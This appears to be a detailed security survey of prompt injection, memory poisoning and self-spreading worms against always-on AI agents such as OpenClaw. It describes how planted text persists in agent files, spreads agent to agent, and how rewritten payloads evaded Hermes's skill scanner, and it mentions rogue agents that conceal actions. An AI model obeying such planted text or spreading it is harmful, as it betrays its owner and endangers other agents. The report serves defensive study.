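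The results for OpenClaw also vary by file. These are averages over GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Where the text goes | Planting succeeded | Triggering succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | 65.6% | 77.8% |
| MEMORY.md | 62.2% | 64.4% |
| USER.md | 65.6% | 56.7% |
| SOUL.md | 71.1% | 56.7% |
| Skill | 37.8% | 54.4% |

Attackers had the most success planting text in SOUL.md, possibly because the models treat a persona as less sensitive than instructions. Once text was planted, the agents followed it most often when it was in AGENTS.md. Skills were the hardest to plant because the agent had to find and install a package, not just add a line to a file. Each figure comes from 90 runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

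Some methods worked well at only one stage. On OpenClaw, attacks that relied on false memories succeeded in 19.0% of cases at the planting stage but 66.7% at the triggering stage. Models may be more likely to accept a claim from their own notes than from a web page.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed at most 1% of the time on two older injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. A good score on such tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent will keep an attacker's text out of its memory. AutoRedClaw is also limited because it used simulated websites and short tasks and didn't follow a planted instruction through weeks of normal use.

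### How OpenClaw has changed heartbeats

A fix proposed on February 16, 2026, removes heartbeats from the session's transcript if they found nothing, so less outside text builds up in the owner's conversation. Zhang and colleagues point out that the fix doesn't separate heartbeats from that conversation, because the model still reads outside content in the session it shares with the owner.

On March 14, OpenClaw added an option to run each heartbeat in a fresh session. The stated purpose was to save money, as it cuts a typical run from about 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000. It should also improve security, because content the heartbeat reads no longer enters the owner's conversation. OpenClaw says the option is still off by default. Most owners would benefit from turning it on, although the heartbeat then runs without the context of what they have been discussing. The agent keeps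 its tools in a fresh session, so an injection during a heartbeat may still be able to alter files.

According to the notes for *v2026.8.1*, an August release, OpenClaw no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md. This closes the exact route HiddenLayer used, but an attacker could target the new checklist or a scheduled job instead. The default wake-up prompt is also narrower than before. It tells the model to follow the checklist and not to revive tasks from earlier chats.

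The same release limited scheduled jobs. Connected tools keep only the permissions they had when someone created or reauthorised the job, and OpenClaw checks these against its current rules at each run. Unattended jobs cannot use tools that need a person's approval. A job planted in a session with broad permissions could still have a lot of power. Jobs can now start on an event or condition as well as at a set time, which gives an attacker more ways to trigger one.

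For email, the release added an optional watcher that passes new messages to a restricted reader agent. It accepts only authenticated mail from listed senders and can't send or change anything. This is much safer than letting the main session read the inbox.

A heartbeat can now record a result without notifying the owner, and OpenClaw then gives that result to the model as background when the owner next writes. This helps the agent keep track of its work, but it also means that something the agent read overnight can still shape its first answer in the morning without the owner having seen it.

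### How OpenClaw now tracks the origin of memories

OpenClaw has made larger changes to memory. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* describes a system that records provenance, meaning where each piece of text came from. Every indexed passage has one of four labels:

- *Owner*: the owner typed it in a trusted channel.
- *Agent*: the agent derived it from the owner's content.
- *Untrusted*: it came from outside, for example from a web page or another member of a group.
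- *System*: it is one of the program's own instructions, such as a heartbeat prompt.

OpenClaw keeps the labels in a database, separate from the text, so wording a note as if it came from the owner doesn't change its label. New observations go into daily notes first. A scheduled background process called dreaming later moves some of them into MEMORY.md, excluding anything with an untrusted or system label and everything from heartbeats and scheduled jobs.

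OpenClaw also tries to track how outside text influences what the agent writes. Once the agent has read a web page, anything it writes in the rest of that turn counts as untrusted. If OpenClaw has recorded MEMORY.md as untrusted, it leaves the whole file out of the automatic context and logs a warning, according to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*. An attacker who can't get a false memory accepted might therefore still stop the agent from loading its real ones.

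The new design is a serious answer to MITRE's criticism, and it should stop a claim read during a heartbeat from entering long-term memory without a request from the owner. In the heartbeat study, however, the owner did ask the agent to save its notes. The agent can still write to MEMORY.md when the owner directly asks it to, and its words are marked untrusted only until the next user message. OpenClaw's description leaves it unclear which label a forum claim would get if the agent read it at noon and saved it at the owner's request in the evening. The study's figures predate the new design, so they don't show how it handles this case.

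The tracking also doesn't cover some tools. Reading a file on the computer doesn't mark a turn as untrusted, so once a stranger's document is on the disk, the agent's summary of it could count as the agent's own work.

OpenClaw's own documents claim different levels of protection. *Memory architecture* states that text from a malicious web page, for example, never gains authority in a later session. *Provenance* acknowledges that the exclusions don't stop tools from writing to files directly and don't make the agent immune to poisoning. *Provenance* is more convincing, because HiddenLayer's attack changed a file with a command, without going through the memory system.

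Stored text may also reach more agents than before. OpenClaw's *Release notes* warn people who run several agents on one gateway that agents with session tools can now, by default, read and search one another's conversations. Text that a stranger planted in one agent's transcript could then enter another agent's context.

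## Attacks that spread from agent to agent

Planted text can also travel between agents that belong to different people, because these agents share group chats, answer one another's email and install the same skills. If each agent that receives the text passes on a working copy, the attack becomes a worm and spreads without further effort from the attacker.

Three things have to happen at each step:

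- The agent accepts the message. The sender check lets it through, and the model does what it asks.
- The text lasts until the agent is next in contact with another agent, usually because it is in a file that the agent loads again.
- The agent passes on a copy that is complete enough to work on the next agent.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes Morris II, an email attack that researchers demonstrated in 2024. The email made each AI assistant that processed it leak data and forward the attacker's text.

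In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) tested the last two conditions by removing an agent's permissions. When the agent couldn't send messages, it kept the attacker's text but couldn't spread it. Removing its permission to write files instead left it able to spread the text but not keep it. Removing both permissions stopped the attack, but the agent could no longer do most of its intended work.

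Zha and Wang used three agent frameworks, which they left unnamed while the developers worked on fixes. In each one, a single message started a chain of three infections, and heartbeats triggered the spread. A separate chain crossed from one framework to another. The study mostly records whether an attack worked, not how often, and the two models it names, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are old.

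### AgentWorm

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, measured how often a worm succeeded against an unmodified copy of OpenClaw, version 2026.3.12. They ran several agents on one computer, each with its own files and settings. The agents could communicate only through a relay that imitated a messaging channel.

The researchers infected the first agent by hand. It then had up to three attempts, each with up to eight turns of conversation, to get another agent to add the worm's text to AGENTS.md, the file of standing instructions. One part of the text took effect at the start of each session, and another told the agent to pass the text on whenever it was active in a shared channel.

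The worm used three routes:

- **Web page:** the infected agent shared a link, and the target fetched the text from there.
- **Skill:** the infected agent recommended a skill whose setup instructions changed AGENTS.md.
- **Direct message:** the infected agent sent the text itself and asked the target to adopt it.

There were also three payloads, the harmful tasks that the worm carried: one collected information about the computer, one used up its resources, and one fetched new instructions from a server. The study ran 50 trials for each combination of route, payload and model, or 2,250 in total. A trial counted as a success only if the worm's text was in AGENTS.md, the payload ran after a restart, and the agent passed the text on during a routine exchange.

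| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

GLM-5 resisted most attacks through links and direct messages but accepted 90% of those through skills, which agents tend to treat as instructions their owner wanted. The researchers had installed the skill packages in advance, so the 82% doesn't account for ClawHub's screening or for agents that would have declined to install the skill.

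The attacker's average success rate rose from 46% after one attempt to 63% after up to three. Kimi's rate almost doubled, from 22% to 40%.

The worm's success seems to depend on its payload. It succeeded in 69% of trials when the payload collected information, 62% when it used up resources and 57% when it fetched orders. Zhang, Wei and colleagues conclude that the payload makes no difference, but with 750 trials of each, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is too large to put down to chance.

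### Restarts and longer chains

In a separate test, the researchers restarted infected agents five times, and the text was still in AGENTS.md in all 90 trials. The researchers also let the worm spread through chains of up to five hops.

| Route | Payload ran again after a restart | Average chain length | Success rate per hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 82% | 4.1 hops | 86% |
| Skill | 90% | 4.8 hops | 96% |
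| Direct message | 78% | 3.0 hops | 74% |

Every agent that reads a web page or skill gets the same text. When an attack spreads through direct messages, each agent has to reproduce the text, and the wording changes along the way. An instruction that began as a coordinator's order could become a colleague's suggestion, which the next agent was less likely to follow.

Both tests appear to have used Minimax, the study's default model and the easiest to infect. Chains would probably be shorter among agents running Kimi or a mixture of models.

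### The test on Hermes Agent

AgentWorm also worked on Hermes Agent, which Nous Research developed independently of OpenClaw. Hermes scans skills when an owner installs them, and its scanner blocked all three original payloads every time. The researchers then rewrote the payloads, and all three new versions passed the scan.

The adapted worm succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on Hermes with Minimax, compared with 91% through skills on OpenClaw with the same model. The rate was lower partly because the worm can't take effect until a conversation leads Hermes to open the skill's full instructions.

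The researchers couldn't test the web route because their test pages were on a private network, and Hermes doesn't open addresses on such networks. That restriction wouldn't block a malicious page on the public internet.

### A model of the spread

Zhang, Wei and colleagues also modelled an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, roughly the number active in April 2026. In each cycle, every infected agent contacts k others, and each contact leads to an infection with probability s. At the start, when almost every contact is uninfected, one infected agent causes k × s new infections per cycle. With five contacts and Minimax's success rate, that is

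5 × 0.84 = 4.2

The total number of infected agents then grows 5.2-fold each cycle. Growth slows as more of the agents they contact already have the worm.

Owners also clean a share c of infected agents in each cycle, but cleaned agents can catch the worm again. The infected share eventually settles where new infections and cleanups balance:

long-run share = 1 − g/b

where b = ln(1 + k × s) and g = −ln(1 − c). The logarithms turn growth and cleanup per cycle into continuous rates that can be compared. If g is at least as large as b, the worm dies out.

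For Kimi, with a 40% success rate and five contacts, b = ln 3, or about 1.10. If owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, g is about 0.051, and the long-run share of infected agents is about 95%. If they clean 50%, g is about 0.69, and the share falls to about 37%.

The formula gives these long-run shares for other cases:

| Success rate | 5 contacts, 5% cleaned | 5 contacts, 50% cleaned | 1 contact, 5% cleaned | 1 contact, 50% cleaned |
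|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% (Minimax) | 97% | 58% | 92% | Dies out |
| 63% (average) | 96% | 51% | 90% | Dies out |
| 40% (Kimi) | 95% | 37% | 85% | Dies out |
| 3.77% (illustration) | 70% | Dies out | Dies out | Dies out |

The last row uses the success rate of indirect injections against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests. Those attacks were not worms, so the row only shows how the formula behaves with a much more resistant model.

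When cleanup is slow, even a large fall in the success rate leaves many agents infected in the long run. The worm survives if k × s exceeds c/(1 − c), which is about 0.053 when owners clean 5% per cycle. With five contacts, it survives at a success rate just above 1%. But a lower success rate slows its spread. By the same equations, the worm would approach its long-run level in about eight cycles with Minimax and about 100 cycles at a success rate of 3.77%.

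### What would change the estimate

The assumption of five contacts per cycle is doubtful, because many owners run an agent that talks only to them and would rarely contact another agent. The model also assumes that every agent is equally likely to contact every other. Real agents mostly contact the same few colleagues' agents, so a worm could soon run out of new targets in one group and would need an agent that also belonged to a second group to spread further.

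A cycle has no fixed length in the model, which makes the cleanup rates hard to interpret. If a cycle lasted half an hour, cleaning 5% of infected agents per cycle would remove the worm from more than 90% of them within a day, which is faster than most hobbyists would manage. If a cycle lasted a week, the worm would need about two months to spread through the Minimax population, and OpenClaw's developers could release a fix in that time.

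The test conditions also favoured the worm. The relay delivered messages through OpenClaw's command line, apparently bypassing the sender checks that would have blocked many of them on real channels. The agents had no other conversations to distract them, and no people were watching who might have objected to a strange request. Zhang, Wei and colleagues expect the worm to spread more slowly in real use.

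Their figures could also understate the danger, because a trial counted as a failure if the payload didn't run, even if the agent passed the text on. Kimi often refused to run the payload after a restart, but it passed the text on in 55% of trials. Replacing the model's 40% with 55% raises the long-run share with 50% cleanup from 37% to 48%.

All five models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and none comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on some of those companies' models. The researchers connected pairs of agents modelled on OpenClaw and wiped the conversation after each session, so only text in the agents' files could carry over to the next. An AI model repeatedly rewrote the attack messages, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best.

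The resulting attacks were instructions to, for example, plant an advert, delete files or run an unknown installer. They spread steadily from agent to agent on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put the text in its SOUL.md, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as Haiku, so more capable models aren't always safer.

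Newer models should resist these attacks better. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about a sixth as often on direct injections as OpenAI's best model of four months earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. But no one has published a test of AgentWorm on the leading models of late 2026.

### What stopped the worm

Zhang, Wei and colleagues tested three sets of written safety rules that OpenClaw users had published, on every model except Nemotron. General advice to be careful cut the worm's success rate from 65% to 55%. Telling the agent to treat outside content as data lowered the rate only slightly further, to 53%. Forbidding the agent to change its own standing files on an outsider's instructions lowered it to 37%. Once the worm's text was in AGENTS.md, the model often gave it as much weight as the owner's rules in the same file.

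Warnings worked far better for Papadopoulos and colleagues, who added a paragraph about self-spreading ideas to SOUL.md. This stopped the attacks almost completely, even when the researchers developed new messages to get around it. Some protected agents also persuaded an infected agent to clean its own files. Their warning described the attack directly, while AgentWorm's text looked like routine setup, which may explain part of the difference. The two studies also used different models. Adding a warning takes little effort and is worth doing, but AgentWorm's results are a good reason not to rely on it.

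Controls outside the model gave clearer results:

| Protection | Text saved in AGENTS.md | Payload ran | Text passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Limits on shell commands | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Limiting shell commands stopped the payloads but hardly affected the worm's spread, because OpenClaw writes files with a separate tool. An agent could therefore carry the worm without doing anything its owner would notice. A payload that didn't need the shell could still have run.

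The sandbox stopped the worm with every route, payload and model tested. Changes to AGENTS.md stayed in a temporary container, which OpenClaw discarded at the end of the session. Other sandboxes would work only if they keep the agent from making lasting changes to its own instructions, which NemoClaw's sandbox does not.

A sandboxed agent might also forward a harmful message before its session ends. AgentWorm's test doesn't rule this out, because it checked for copies of the message only afterwards, in a new channel.

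### How many owners used a sandbox

Almost nobody seems to have used the protection that worked. In April 2026, Zhang, Wei and colleagues collected 104 OpenClaw configuration files from public GitHub projects, of which 82 were usable. None of these enabled the sandbox, and only three limited which commands the agent could run. Fifty-one required a login at the gateway, but that doesn't help against a worm that arrives through a chat the agent already reads.

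The sample is small and unrepresentative. Many of the files were templates or backups, and only 14 came from active deployments. Companies with stricter security are less likely to publish their settings. Still, the result fits OpenClaw's decision to leave the sandbox off by default.

Inconvenience may explain some of the gaps. One owner reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands and then loosened the settings. Zhang, Wei and colleagues recommend turning the sandbox on by default, which would protect people who never look at the settings.

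### Moltbook and the search for a real outbreak

There is no known outbreak of a self-copying attack among always-on agents, and no independent team appears to have repeated the AgentWorm tests.

Moltbook would be an obvious place for such an attack to start, because many agents check it about every half hour. By June 2026, it listed 2.9 million registered agents, about 207,000 of them with a verified human owner. These numbers overstate how many independent agents use it. Data exposed in February showed that 17,000 people had registered 1.5 million agents, and people had directed or written many of the best-known posts.

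Papadopoulos and colleagues searched real Moltbook activity and found several attempts to start self-spreading messages, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully. They also built a private copy of the site and tested the method that had worked between pairs of agents. It failed there. The agents trusted public posts less than direct messages, other posts diluted the attack, and an infected agent's own posts were too weak to infect the next agent. They got moderate spread only on Gemini 3 Flash, by adding an install script that overwrote SOUL.md directly.

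OpenAI has also found self-copying injections, but only in simulations. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, describes agents that copied an attacker's text into outgoing emails, files and Slack messages. Each published example involves only one agent, so the examples show that models will copy the text but not that it would spread through a chain of agents. OpenAI now includes self-copying attacks in its training, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026).

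A slower kind of worm can spread through Microsoft's Copilot for Word. In a demonstration reported by Joos (2026) in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, Håkon Måløy got Copilot to copy hidden instructions from a source document into a new one. The new document could then infect others, but only when someone used it as a source. Microsoft confirmed the problem in March 2026, and two attempted fixes failed. Måløy published his findings after 144 days, while the flaw was still open.

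Attackers may have little reason to use a worm on a public network such as Moltbook, where any post can reach any agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that flooding the site with automated posts could be easier. They think a worm would be more useful inside a company, where an attacker may be able to write only to a customer-service agent but want to reach one with access to payments. If the two agents don't message each other directly, the attacker's text has to pass through the agents between them.

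## What the published threat models cover

OpenClaw has at least four published threat models: its own, an investigation by MITRE, an academic taxonomy, and an analysis published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. OWASP also lists risks for AI agents in general. They sort many of the same attacks differently, so an attack with its own entry in one may be missing from another.

### OpenClaw's own model

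OpenClaw's community maintains a threat model to collect threats and decide which to deal with first. OpenClaw divides the system at five trust boundaries:

| Boundary | What crosses it | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Channel access | Messages from chat apps | Pairing, allowlists, gateway login |
| Session isolation | Messages on their way to a conversation | Separate sessions, tool rules for each agent |
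| Tool execution | The model's tool calls | Sandbox or command approval |
| External content | Web pages, emails, webhooks | Tags around untrusted text, a security notice |
| Supply chain | Skills from ClawHub | Scans and checks on publishers |

The model lists 22 threats, grouped by the attacker's immediate goal, such as gaining access, running commands or keeping access. It ranks 13 of them by likelihood and impact. Direct prompt injection and malicious skills rank highest, with high likelihood and critical impact. The top group also includes credential theft, with medium likelihood and critical impact.

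These rankings involve some judgement, since unauthorised commands have the same two ratings as credential theft but are one priority level lower. Indirect injection is also a level below direct injection, which looks wrong for an owner with default settings. A stranger has to get past the pairing check to message the agent, but anyone can email an inbox that the agent reads. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect attacks succeeded far more often than direct ones.

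OpenClaw combines some of the threats into three attack chains:

- An attacker publishes a malicious skill, gets it past ClawHub's checks and steals credentials.
- An attacker injects a prompt, gets around the command approval and runs commands.
- An attacker plants instructions on a web page, and the agent follows them and sends data out.

The second chain assumes that the agent needs approval to run commands. But according to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, an agent with a single trusted owner can by default run commands on the owner's machine without asking. On such an installation, the attacker does not need to bypass approval.

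OpenClaw has become more optimistic about direct injection since February, when it called the remaining risk critical because the software could detect attacks but not block them. *Execution (AML.TA0005)* now says the risk depends on the model. It cites a 2026 public contest in which attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. To count as a success, an attack had to carry out the harmful action and conceal it, so the rates for the action alone may have been higher. It also says attackers who adapt still succeed more than 80% of the time against the best defences. The entry still rates the likelihood "high", which seems right for a determined attacker.

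### MITRE's investigation

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue helps defenders recognise the same techniques across products. On February 9, 2026, MITRE published an analysis of four OpenClaw cases: the exposed control interfaces, O'Reilly's poisoned skill, the one-click takeover and HiddenLayer's web page that gained lasting control. MITRE matched the techniques to possible defences and noted whether each technique had been used in real attacks or only demonstrated.

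MITRE uses this maturity rating as a rough guide to likelihood. That is reasonable when nobody has good incident statistics, but researchers and criminals may favour different attacks.

The investigation found seven new techniques that MITRE calls unique to OpenClaw, though its table doesn't mark which they are. MITRE also says that people had already demonstrated or used all the techniques elsewhere, so "unique" is probably too strong.

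The table is more useful for showing where defences were missing. MITRE listed defences against malicious links, sandbox escapes and changes to the agent's configuration as still under investigation. It listed memory poisoning as a separate technique. It also identified a basic design problem in which one agent read untrusted text and took powerful actions, using the same memory for both, and recommended separating those parts. OpenClaw's threat model borrows its categories from ATLAS, but its list of ATLAS techniques doesn't include memory poisoning.

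### Ten surfaces and six stages

Suwansathit and colleagues built their taxonomy to show where OpenClaw's flaws are and at which stage of an attack someone could exploit them. They divide the system into ten surfaces, or places where an attacker can interact with it, and count the advisories for each.

| Surface | By the February snapshot | By April 15 | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
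| Channel input | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command filter | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool calls | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container (sandbox) | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host computer | 0 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Model provider | 0 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Communication between agents | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% |

The six stages are initial access, context manipulation, execution, credential access, privilege escalation and impact. Five come from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Suwansathit and colleagues added context manipulation, in which the attacker changes what the model treats as true without running any code. The software then receives a permitted tool call and can't detect that an attacker prompted it.

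Communication between agents is the only surface they consider exploitable at all six stages, although it has just one advisory.

### MAESTRO and OWASP's list

MAESTRO is a general method for examining AI agents in seven layers: the model, its data, the agent framework, the infrastructure, monitoring, security rules and the wider ecosystem of plugins and other agents. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026), written for the Cloud Security Alliance, applies MAESTRO to OpenClaw's code. Each entry gives a threat's severity rating and a proposed or existing defence, and most also name the part of the code involved.

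This makes the analysis convenient for developers, but it overstates some defences. On February 20, Huang wrote that failed logins at the gateway triggered limits and lockouts. Six days later, Oasis Security's ClawJacked report showed that the gateway exempted local connections. Huang's monitoring layer is more valuable because it includes features OpenClaw lacked altogether, such as a way to detect unusual tool use.

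OWASP's list is for anyone who builds or runs agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the current edition in December 2025, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the entries.

| Entry | Risk |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Malicious content changes the agent's goals or decisions |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully |
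| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent leaks or misuses access it has been given |
| ASI04 Supply chain | A compromised tool, plugin or agent changes behaviour or exposes data |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent runs unsafe code without proper isolation or review |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Planted text affects later behaviour |
| ASI07 Insecure communication between agents | Forged messages mislead other agents |
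| ASI08 Cascading failures | One false signal spreads through automated systems |
| ASI09 Exploitation of human trust | A convincing explanation gets a person to approve something harmful |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent conceals things or acts on its own aims |

The entries overlap. OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026).

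Memory poisoning has a separate entry because the harm can continue long after the first injection. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes an attack on Claude Code that researchers at Cisco called MemoryTrap. A developer downloaded a project and let Claude Code install the packages it needed. The installation planted text in Claude Code's persistent memory and hooks, so the attack continued in other projects and after a restart. Anthropic closed the most powerful route by removing user memories from the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model gives the most weight.

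### One email through five models

Suppose a stranger sends an email asking the agent to note that the owner's backups now go to a new server. The agent reads it during a heartbeat and saves the address in its memory. A week later, the owner asks for a backup, and the agent sends the files to the stranger.

| Threat model | Reading the email | Saving the address | Sending the files |
|---|---|---|---|
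| OpenClaw | Indirect prompt injection | No entry | Data theft, if the agent uses its web or messaging tool |
| MITRE | Indirect prompt injection | Context poisoning (memory) | Exfiltration through an agent's tool |
| Suwansathit and colleagues | Initial access, then context manipulation | Context manipulation | Execution, then impact |
| Huang | Injection through messaging channels | Vector store poisoning | Tool misuse through prompt injection |
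| OWASP | Agent goal hijack | Memory and context poisoning | Tool misuse |

OpenClaw's threat model lists poisoned emails as a way in, but not the poisoned memory that can result. Its three threats under persistence are malicious skills, poisoned updates to skills and changes to the agent's configuration. OpenClaw addresses poisoned memory elsewhere, through labels that record where each memory came from, but someone using the threat model as a checklist could protect the inbox and the tools without looking at the memory.

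Huang's entry for memory concerns a vector store, a database that finds passages by similarity of meaning. One proposed defence is to ignore memories only loosely related to the request. That wouldn't help here, because the agent should find a note about backups when the owner asks for a backup.

MITRE gives the best account of the last step. It warns that the agent chooses its tools partly based on untrusted memories, and that old memories could lead it to send data out without anyone's approval. This connects the transfer to the email from a week earlier. A defender using the other models could look at the transfer on its own and see only a backup the owner had requested.

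No entry in the table mentions the heartbeat, although the owner may never see what the agent reads during it. A threat model for an always-on agent should cover unattended reading separately and specify which tools and files the agent can use while it reads.

### Who the attacker and the owner are

All five models include malicious or compromised add-ons, but they differ in which people writing to the agent they treat as possible attackers. OpenClaw's model covers attacks by strangers, but it supports only one person, or a team whose members trust each other, on each gateway. A malicious member of an approved group is therefore a danger that OpenClaw isn't guaranteed to contain.

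Huang pays more attention to agents shared by several people, and rates unauthorised group access and leaks between users as high-severity threats. However, Huang describes separate sessions as the default, whereas according to OpenClaw's current documentation, all direct messages share one session by default.

OpenClaw's own documents also differ on how much protection a session gives. The threat model counts session isolation as a trust boundary, but according to the trust model, a session identifier only directs messages to the right conversation and doesn't prove that someone is allowed to read it. An owner who relies on the threat model alone could easily trust separate sessions too much.

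OWASP's entry on human trust adds the risk that an attacker uses the agent to manipulate its owner, as the fake Yahoo Finance skill did. OpenClaw's threat model relies more on the owner to catch mistakes. It lists command approvals as the defence against altered tool requests, and describes the remaining risk as high because approval depends on the owner's judgement.

An attacker who only posts false information is harder to classify. If the email had only stated that the backups had moved, it would have contained no instruction, so it would not have met OpenClaw's definition of indirect injection as malicious instructions in fetched content. Context manipulation covers this case well because it includes changing the model's beliefs. OWASP's goal hijack also fits because it covers content that alters the agent's decisions.

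### When OpenClaw treats an injection as a vulnerability

OpenClaw ranks direct prompt injection among its most serious risks but closes most reports of it without action. It counts an injection as a vulnerability only if the injection also gets past a rule, a login or a sandbox. OpenClaw says an early version of this policy excluded prompt injection altogether.

A prompt-injected model could get around OpenClaw's settings guard. The GitHub Advisory Database rates this flaw as high severity because OpenClaw doesn't consider the model trustworthy and the guard was an explicit boundary between the model and the owner. The backup email would probably not qualify as a vulnerability because no safeguard failed. The agent was allowed to read mail, save notes and send files.

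The rule is reasonable because owners choose their own model and OpenClaw's developers can't repair Claude or GPT. Without it, someone could file a new report for every wording that fools any supported model, and the volunteers would have less time for flaws they can fix. The rule also fits OpenClaw's advice to assume that an attacker can manipulate the model and to limit the damage. A risk can rank high in a threat model without being a bug, because a threat model is supposed to include dangers that no patch can remove.

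But the rule works badly when an installation has few safeguards to bypass. If the sandbox is off and commands need no approval, an agent following injected instructions can delete the owner's files without crossing any boundary that OpenClaw recognises. The same injection might count as a vulnerability on a better-protected installation, where it would have to bypass a safeguard. Owners who keep the default settings are therefore more exposed to these attacks and less likely to see an advisory about them.

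A report can also fall outside the policy because of how the researcher demonstrates the attack. OpenClaw excludes reports that require write access to files such as MEMORY.md. This makes sense if the attacker already controls the computer, but less so if an email got the agent to write to the file. A researcher who begins the test with an altered file may not be able to show that an email could have caused the change.

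OpenClaw could keep the rule and still accept reports of severe harm under default settings, treating them as problems with the defaults, which developers can fix even when they can't fix the model. The newer memory labels should also bring more attacks within the policy's scope, since an email that got around them would presumably have bypassed a rule.

### What advisory counts measure

The exclusion helps explain why only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the context window. Most of those that Suwansathit and colleagues describe involve the software putting outside text where it didn't belong. In one, OpenClaw added information about a Slack channel to the system prompt, and in another it included text from error logs. Developers could fix these by handling the text differently. When an ordinary email gets the model to follow an attacker's instructions, there is no similar bug to fix, so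 the attack isn't counted.

The number of advisories also depends on how much attention researchers pay. A coordinated audit between January 31 and February 16 produced the first 73, about four a day. Another 150 followed by the end of February, more than twelve a day, and the rate then fell to about five a day until mid-April. The rate rose in late February because more people were looking and developers were still merging repairs from the audit, since the code can't have become three times as dangerous and then improved just as quickly.

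Shares can be misleading for the same reason. The command filter's share of advisories fell from 24.2% to 16.4%, even though its total rose, because researchers had found even more flaws in the gateway and the channels.

One mistake can also produce many advisories, as happened when the channel adapters matched people by names that could be changed. Communication between agents has only one advisory, but that is little evidence of how dangerous a worm would be. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a flaw in which OpenClaw stored a message from another agent's session as if a user had typed it. An attacker who controlled one agent could use this to give orders to others. The developers fixed it by recording where such messages came from and labelling them for the model.

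Comparing products by their advisory totals is even riskier. In the survey of 53 agent projects that Help Net Security describes, the automation platform n8n had the most advisories, with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22. OpenClaw had 470 by mid-April but isn't in the survey's top five, presumably because the survey didn't track it. Even a complete list would partly measure how closely each project is examined and how openly it publishes its flaws.

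OWASP faced this problem when it updated its separate list for language-model applications. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that expert votes counted for 75% of the ranking and data from 6,639 incidents for 25%. Prompt injection stayed first despite few recorded incidents. OWASP attributes the low number to a "defense effect": companies work hard to block injections, so fewer succeed. That may be partly right, but attacks could also be rare, or victims might not recognise or report them. The incident data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

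The advisory totals are still useful for deciding where to look for bugs. The gateway has the most advisories, and it would be a concern even without them because it connects every other part of the system. The sandbox has far fewer, but 16 of its 39 are high or critical severity, a similar proportion to the gateway's. The low totals for memory, injection and agent-to-agent attacks are much weaker evidence that those areas are safe.

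### Guidance from public bodies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a programme on standards for AI agents in early 2026 and asked for comments on how to secure the agents, according to the law firm Pillsbury. NIST followed with three publications in October and November. They call AI "super intelligence" because a September executive order requires federal agencies to use that term, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

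*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the most relevant paper to always-on agents. It sets out ten principles for businesses and consumers. Under these principles, an agent should have its own identity, separate from its owner's but traceable to whoever started the agent. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and a person should be involved when the stakes are high. The system should control what the agent is allowed to do, regardless of what the model attempts, and keep a record that the agent can't alter.

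In the backup email example, these principles could stop the transfer if using the new server required separate permission, and the record would help the owner trace what had happened. They wouldn't by themselves reveal to the agent that the address in its memory came from a stranger. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't meet every principle.

On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents involving highly capable agents. It is mainly for organisations that train or test such agents, although it may also help those that deploy them. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions against its operator's rules or safeguards without instructions from the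 operator or an attacker.

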